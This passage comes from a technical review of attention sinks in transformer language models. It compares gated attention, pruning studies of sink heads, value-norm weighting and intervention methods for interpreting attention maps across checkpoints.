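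The available long-context results favour the gated model. Defenders of Barbero and colleagues' view could consider these a better test than perplexity on ordinary text, since over-mixing should do most harm in long contexts. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the model that Qiu and colleagues trained with gates scored 58.8 on the RULER benchmark at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the version without them. Both were tested beyond the length they were trained on. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu and colleagues argue that first-token sinks themselves harm retrieval from long texts. They say that keeping the sink's key apart from the others forces queries and keys into two opposed groups and makes ordinary tokens harder to distinguish.

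These results show that a model can get the benefit of limited mixing without a sink. They don't refute the over-mixing account, because a gate limits mixing too.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* offers evidence that sinks help. In its pretraining runs, models with higher sink rates generally did better on standard tasks. A masking method designed to make the first-token sink form earlier outperformed gated attention on most of these tasks. When the models trained on five times the compute-optimal amount of data, the advantage of gating shrank, but the masking method stayed effective.

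So strengthening the sink may be as good a remedy as replacing it, at least in models of this size. But the link between sink rate and performance is a correlation, and it doesn't always hold. Leaving BOS out of the training loss improved performance even where it lowered the sink rate.

Much of the dispute is about what "necessary" means. Ran-Milo proves that a softmax head needs a sink to output exactly zero when its task is inactive, and Súkeník and colleagues prove a more general version. Neither result applies to gated heads, and Ran-Milo says explicitly that some architectures can avoid sinks. In a standard softmax model, a sink is an easy way to switch a head off, which helps explain why training produces one. It is not yet known how much worse such a model would perform with neither a sink nor a substitute. Repeating the changed-word test on matched models with and without gates would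 at least show whether a gate limits the spread of the change as well as a sink does.

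## What does attention on a sink say about information flow?

A large attention weight on a sink usually means the head is taking little information from any token. The sink's value vector has a small norm, so it adds almost nothing to the head's output, and the other tokens share the remaining attention. Attention maps are therefore a poor record of information flow in models with strong sinks. They are even less reliable for comparing checkpoints, because the maps change as sinks form, whether or not the heads' functions change.

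### Attention weight and contribution

Before a head's weighted sum of values reaches the residual stream, it passes through the head's own part of the output matrix, $W_O$. Through one head, position $j$ therefore adds the following vector to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

An attention map shows only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, not the lengths of the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a sink whose value has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a noun whose value has length 2. Before the output matrix is applied, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the noun one of length 0.4. The noun's contribution is five times as long as the sink's, even though its attention weight is only a quarter as large.

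The output matrix can change the comparison again, because it stretches some directions more than others. If it made the sink's value ten times longer and the noun's half as long, the contributions would be 0.8 and 0.2. The layer then adds up the contributions of all its heads. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that two heads can cancel each other in this sum, so even a large contribution from one head may never reach the residual stream.

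The weight on the sink still matters, because it controls how much the other tokens contribute. In the example, the noun adds a vector of length 0.4, but it would add one of length 2 if it received all the attention. A high weight on a sink is therefore better evidence that a head has reduced its output than that it has taken information from the sink.

Contributions also describe flow between positions, not between words. By the middle of the network, the vector at a noun's position contains information from earlier words, and a head that reads it may be using that information instead of the noun itself.

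### Evidence that sinks contribute little

Clark and colleagues' gradient test had already suggested that attention to SEP has little effect in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) offered a reason in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*. They measured the length of each weighted vector instead of the attention weight alone, and found that BERT's special tokens contribute much less than their weights suggest because their vectors are short.

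Neither test removes anything from the model, and a short vector could still point in a direction that later layers respond to strongly. Removing whole heads tests more directly how they affect the model's predictions.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each question, they scored every head, set the outputs of the most inactive-looking heads to zero, and recorded the model's answer, so the zeroed heads could differ between questions. They compared 12 scores, including the average attention on the first token and scores based on the lengths of the value vectors or of the head's output. The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the full model's.

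| Model | Chosen by first-token attention (%) | Chosen by the best other score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

The comparison somewhat favours the other scores, because the last column shows the best of eleven for each model. But one score, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, was the best of the 12 in 8 of the 14 models. In three models, the paper compares this score directly with first-token attention, and identifies 8.6% of heads as removable using the score and 2.6% using first-token attention.

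First-token attention performed poorly partly because some sinks are elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and the OLMo-2 models have another sink further into the text. A head can also attend heavily to the first token and still have a substantial output. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each score to select about 10% of the heads. For every score based on values or outputs, fewer than 19% of the selected heads were also among those with the most first-token attention, compared with about 10% expected by chance. This overlap may understate the relationship, because most heads in this model attend heavily to the first token and the top tenth may differ little from many of the rest.

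### Removing sink heads for good

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) view attention more favourably as a guide in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. When they removed heads one at a time, removing those with the most attention on BOS barely changed MMLU accuracy. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model with 1,024 heads rarely depends on any single one. They then permanently removed the heads with the highest BOS attention, with the following results at a pruning ratio of 12.5%.

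| Model | Average of eight multiple-choice tests (%) | Perplexity | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49.1 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

The multiple-choice scores barely change, as we would expect if the removed heads did nothing. The mathematics scores fall by 9% to 63% of their original value. Sok and colleagues describe sink heads as dumping grounds for surplus attention, but that description doesn't fit a model that loses most of its ability to solve word problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing twice as many heads lowered the multiple-choice average only to 63.1% but raised perplexity to 20.6, almost three times its original value.

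The choice of text may explain some of the damage. Sok and colleagues ranked the heads by their attention on MMLU questions, and a head that is dormant there could be active while the model works through a calculation. Guo and colleagues had found a head in Llama-2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on computer code. Written solutions are also long, so a small error at each token has more chances to make the final answer wrong.

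The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sok and colleagues found that pruning heads by their attention on BOS preserved multiple-choice accuracy better than pruning by the size of their weights and activations. They didn't test the length of a head's output, the score that did best for Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. BOS attention could therefore be a better pruning criterion than weight size and a worse one than output length. The results are similar in Llama-3.1-8B, the one model that both studies pruned by attention on the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 8.6% of heads before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%, and Sok and colleagues lost 1.9 percentage points on the same test at a pruning ratio of 12.5%.

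### Induction heads that became sinks

The best evidence on what a head loses when it becomes a sink comes from Xu's tests of former induction heads. Xu set these heads' outputs to zero, both at the checkpoint where induction first appeared and at the end of training, and measured how often the model correctly completed the pattern A B … A. For comparison, Xu removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers, repeating this 4 to 8 times.

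| Heads removed | What they attended to at the end | Change in accuracy when induction formed (points) | Change in accuracy at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three former induction heads | First token | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia, final induction heads | Induction target | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE, all former induction heads | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, one former induction head | First token | – | −0.3 |
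| OLMoE, another former induction head | Earlier copy of the same token | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, a head that never did induction | Earlier copy of the same token | – | −3.2 |

One former induction head became a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its earlier occurrence. It still mattered for the task, unlike the former induction heads that became sinks. Xu explains this by treating the detection of an earlier occurrence as one step of induction, so that the head moved to a different part of the same process. The last row supports this explanation, since removing a head that had only ever detected duplicates did about as much harm as removing this one.

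In OLMoE, attention to the relevant token would have been a misleading measure of whether either kind of head still mattered. The duplicate-token head's attention to the induction target had fallen from 156 times the baseline to the baseline itself, so the head appeared to have lost its function, but removing it still hurt performance. The head that became a sink still attended to the induction target at 20 times the baseline, yet removing it had no clear effect.

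At the end of training, the models completed only about 4% to 5% of the patterns correctly, so a loss of 3 points is most of their remaining ability. But removing a single random set of heads could also shift accuracy by several points. Comparing against several random sets makes the result more credible. For the former induction head that became a duplicate-token head, the loss was 5.5 standard deviations below the average for random heads.

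Only one model had a head that moved from induction to duplicate detection, and the test covers only one task on random tokens. The heads that became sinks may still do something useful on other text, since Xu's result shows only that they left the induction circuit.

### When a sink does carry information

A sink on the first token can't carry information about the rest of the text because of causal masking. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) lift this restriction in a single layer, letting BOS attend to every prompt token while the model processes the prompt. All other positions keep their usual mask, and the model's weights don't change.

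In two Qwen models that take images and text, BOS had almost the same vector for every input before the edit. After the edit, Zhu and colleagues tried to match each BOS vector to its prompt among 500 candidates, representing each prompt by the average vector of its other tokens. At the best layer, they matched 68% correctly in one model and 97% in the other, compared with 0.2% by chance.

The edit also raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on four text tests from 56.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9%. Later tokens can therefore use a sink's contents if it has any. But the experiment used an edited model, and it supports the view that an ordinary BOS sink is empty.

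Once BOS carried information about the prompt, it received less attention, but the size of the drop didn't track the size of the benefit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention on BOS fell by 2 percentage points, and the gain over the best competing method was 3.6 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention on BOS fell by 52 percentage points, and the gain was 1.4 points.

Unlike a sink on the first token, sinks further into the input can collect information before later tokens read them. According to Zhu and colleagues, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) argue that sinks in models for text, images and sound encode structured, global information that affects what the model generates. Zhu and colleagues also describe Choi and colleagues (2026), who distinguish sinks that come from the image encoder from those that form in the language model, and find a trade-off between representing the whole scene and preserving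 local detail. An image encoder usually lets every patch attend to every other, so a sink formed there could plausibly summarise the image. Neither finding can apply to an ordinary BOS token at the start of a causal model's input.

A sink can also affect the model without carrying any information about the input. Sok and colleagues suggest that sink heads add nearly the same vector to the residual stream each time. Each vector may be small, but the vectors from many heads can add up. If 200 heads each add a vector of length 0.05 in the same direction, the total has length 10. If the directions are random, the total length is about 0.7. Later layers learn to work with the total, so removing it can harm the model's performance even though it barely varies.

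Zeroing a head therefore removes both any information it carried and its constant output. Replacing the output with its average over many texts would remove only the information. The two methods can have very different effects, as Sun and colleagues found when they tried both on the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Sok and colleagues mention a pruning method that makes this kind of correction, but they left it out so that their results would reflect only the choice of heads. Some of the damage in their mathematics and perplexity results could come from losing the constant outputs.

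### Misreading a series of checkpoints

When a sink forms, attention to all other tokens has to fall. If the sink's value is close to zero, this scales the head's output by $1-s$, where $s$ is the attention on the sink. Suppose $s$ rises from 0 to 0.75 between two checkpoints while the value vectors grow to four times their length. Every content token now receives 75% less attention, but the head's output is exactly the same. Training can produce this kind of compensation because it adjusts the value and output matrices along with the queries and keys. A plot of attention to content tokens would then show a steep decline even though the head's output had not changed.

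Entropy, a common measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, has a similar problem. In bits, it splits into two parts:

$$H = \underbrace{-s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)}_{\text{sink against everything else}} + (1-s)\,\tilde H$$

where $\tilde H$ is the entropy of the attention among the other tokens. A head that attends evenly to 64 tokens has an entropy of 6 bits. If the first token becomes a sink with a weight of 0.9 and the other 63 still share the rest evenly, entropy drops to about 1.1 bits. The head seems to have become highly selective, although it makes no more distinction between content tokens than before.

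A sink can also make a head look less focused than it is. A head that gives all its attention to one word has an entropy of zero. If a sink takes half of that attention, the entropy rises to 1 bit, even though the head still gives no attention to any other word.

These effects could be large in real training runs. In Xu's data for OLMo 1B, most heads became sinks between two neighbouring checkpoints. Average attention to content tokens probably fell sharply over that interval, but the number of induction heads stayed about the same. Someone looking only at average attention might conclude that the model had stopped using much of its context.

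A sink can also distort Xu's own measure, which is attention to a target relative to a baseline. Assume that the baseline is the average over all the other tokens, including the first. On a sequence of 256 tokens, a head that gives the induction target 60% of its attention scores about 380. If a sink then takes 90% and the rest keeps its old proportions, the target gets 6% and the score drops to about 16, well below the threshold of 50 for an induction head. We can't tell from attention alone whether larger value vectors have made up for the loss. Xu's ablations are useful here because they show that the former induction heads in Pythia had stopped contributing to the task.

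A model's dependence on its heads can also change during fine-tuning even when the heads' scores look much the same. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the distributions of their scores before and after fine-tuning and concluded that it hardly changes how heads behave. But in OLMo-2-7B, the share of heads they could zero on MMLU rose from 8.3% in the base model to 19.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning. This jump may be partly noise, because the share fell slightly on one of two other tests and rose only slightly on the other.

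Researchers also need to use the same test text at every checkpoint. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct by first-token attention, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on a test of physical common sense. The selected heads were concentrated in late layers on MMLU and in early layers on the other test. When they instead selected heads by the length of each head's output vector relative to the layer, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435, and the selected heads were in similar layers on both tests.

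### Comparing the remedies

Three corrections are common, and each leaves something out.

| Remedy | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the sink and renormalise | How a head divides its remaining attention | How much the head contributes |
| Weight attention by value norm | The length of the vector that each token adds | Its direction, and its effect on predictions |
| Intervene and measure the output | How much the model's predictions depend on the head | What the head carried, and its role on other inputs |

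Dropping the sink means dividing the other weights by $1-s$. This suits questions about preference, such as whether a head favours nouns over verbs, and it removes both errors in the entropy example. But it makes a dormant head look active. A head that gives 60% and 40% of its attention to two words has the same renormalised map as one that gives them 0.6% and 0.4% and leaves 99% on the sink. If both heads have the same value vectors for those words, the words contribute 100 times as much to the first head's output. The researcher also has to locate every sink, including those on delimiters or the second token.

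Renormalising attention weights during analysis doesn't change the model, but doing so inside the model can ruin its output, as happened when Xiao and colleagues dropped Llama-2-13B's first tokens from memory. ZeroTuning makes a gentler change by multiplying the first token's weight by a factor and then renormalising. If the sink's weight is 0.9 and the factor is 0.5, the sink's share falls only to 0.82, but the other tokens' combined share rises from 0.10 to 0.18, so they contribute 80% more. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ZeroTuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 56.2% to 56.8%, a gain smaller than the typical variation between runs.

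Weighting attention by the length of the value vector preserves the difference between active and dormant heads, and it would identify the noun in the first example as the larger contributor. Ideally, the measurement comes after the output matrix. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried head outputs before and after that matrix in three models, and the average share of heads they could remove differed little (8.6% before and 8.3% after).

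Lengths still need a reference point. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 may be the longest of any head in the first layer and the shortest in the last. Lengths are also hard to compare between checkpoints if the residual stream grows during training, because a vector of the same length then changes the stream's direction less. Adding up lengths ignores cancellation. If two tokens add opposite vectors of length 1, the lengths total 2 but the vectors sum to zero. A constant vector also counts as much as one of the same length that varies with the text, so this measure can't separate a fixed bias from information.

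Intervening is the only one of the three that shows whether the model's predictions depend on a head. The result depends on the test, as the gap between multiple-choice questions and mathematics in Sok and colleagues' results shows, and on whether the head's output is replaced with zero or an average. If several heads have the same function, removing one may have no effect because the others still perform it. Removing too much at once also makes the result hard to interpret. When Sok and colleagues removed the 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 attention layers with the most attention on BOS, perplexity rose to about 2.5 million. Those layers also contained heads that weren't sinks, so the increase doesn't show what the sink heads did.

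Interventions also take a lot of compute, since testing every head at every checkpoint means running the model thousands of times. Measuring the length of each head's output takes little compute and can narrow the list. Researchers could then remove the remaining candidates, replacing their outputs with zero in one test and with their average in another, and compare the effects with those of removing random heads from the same layers. This would distinguish heads that have become inactive from those that only look inactive on the attention map.
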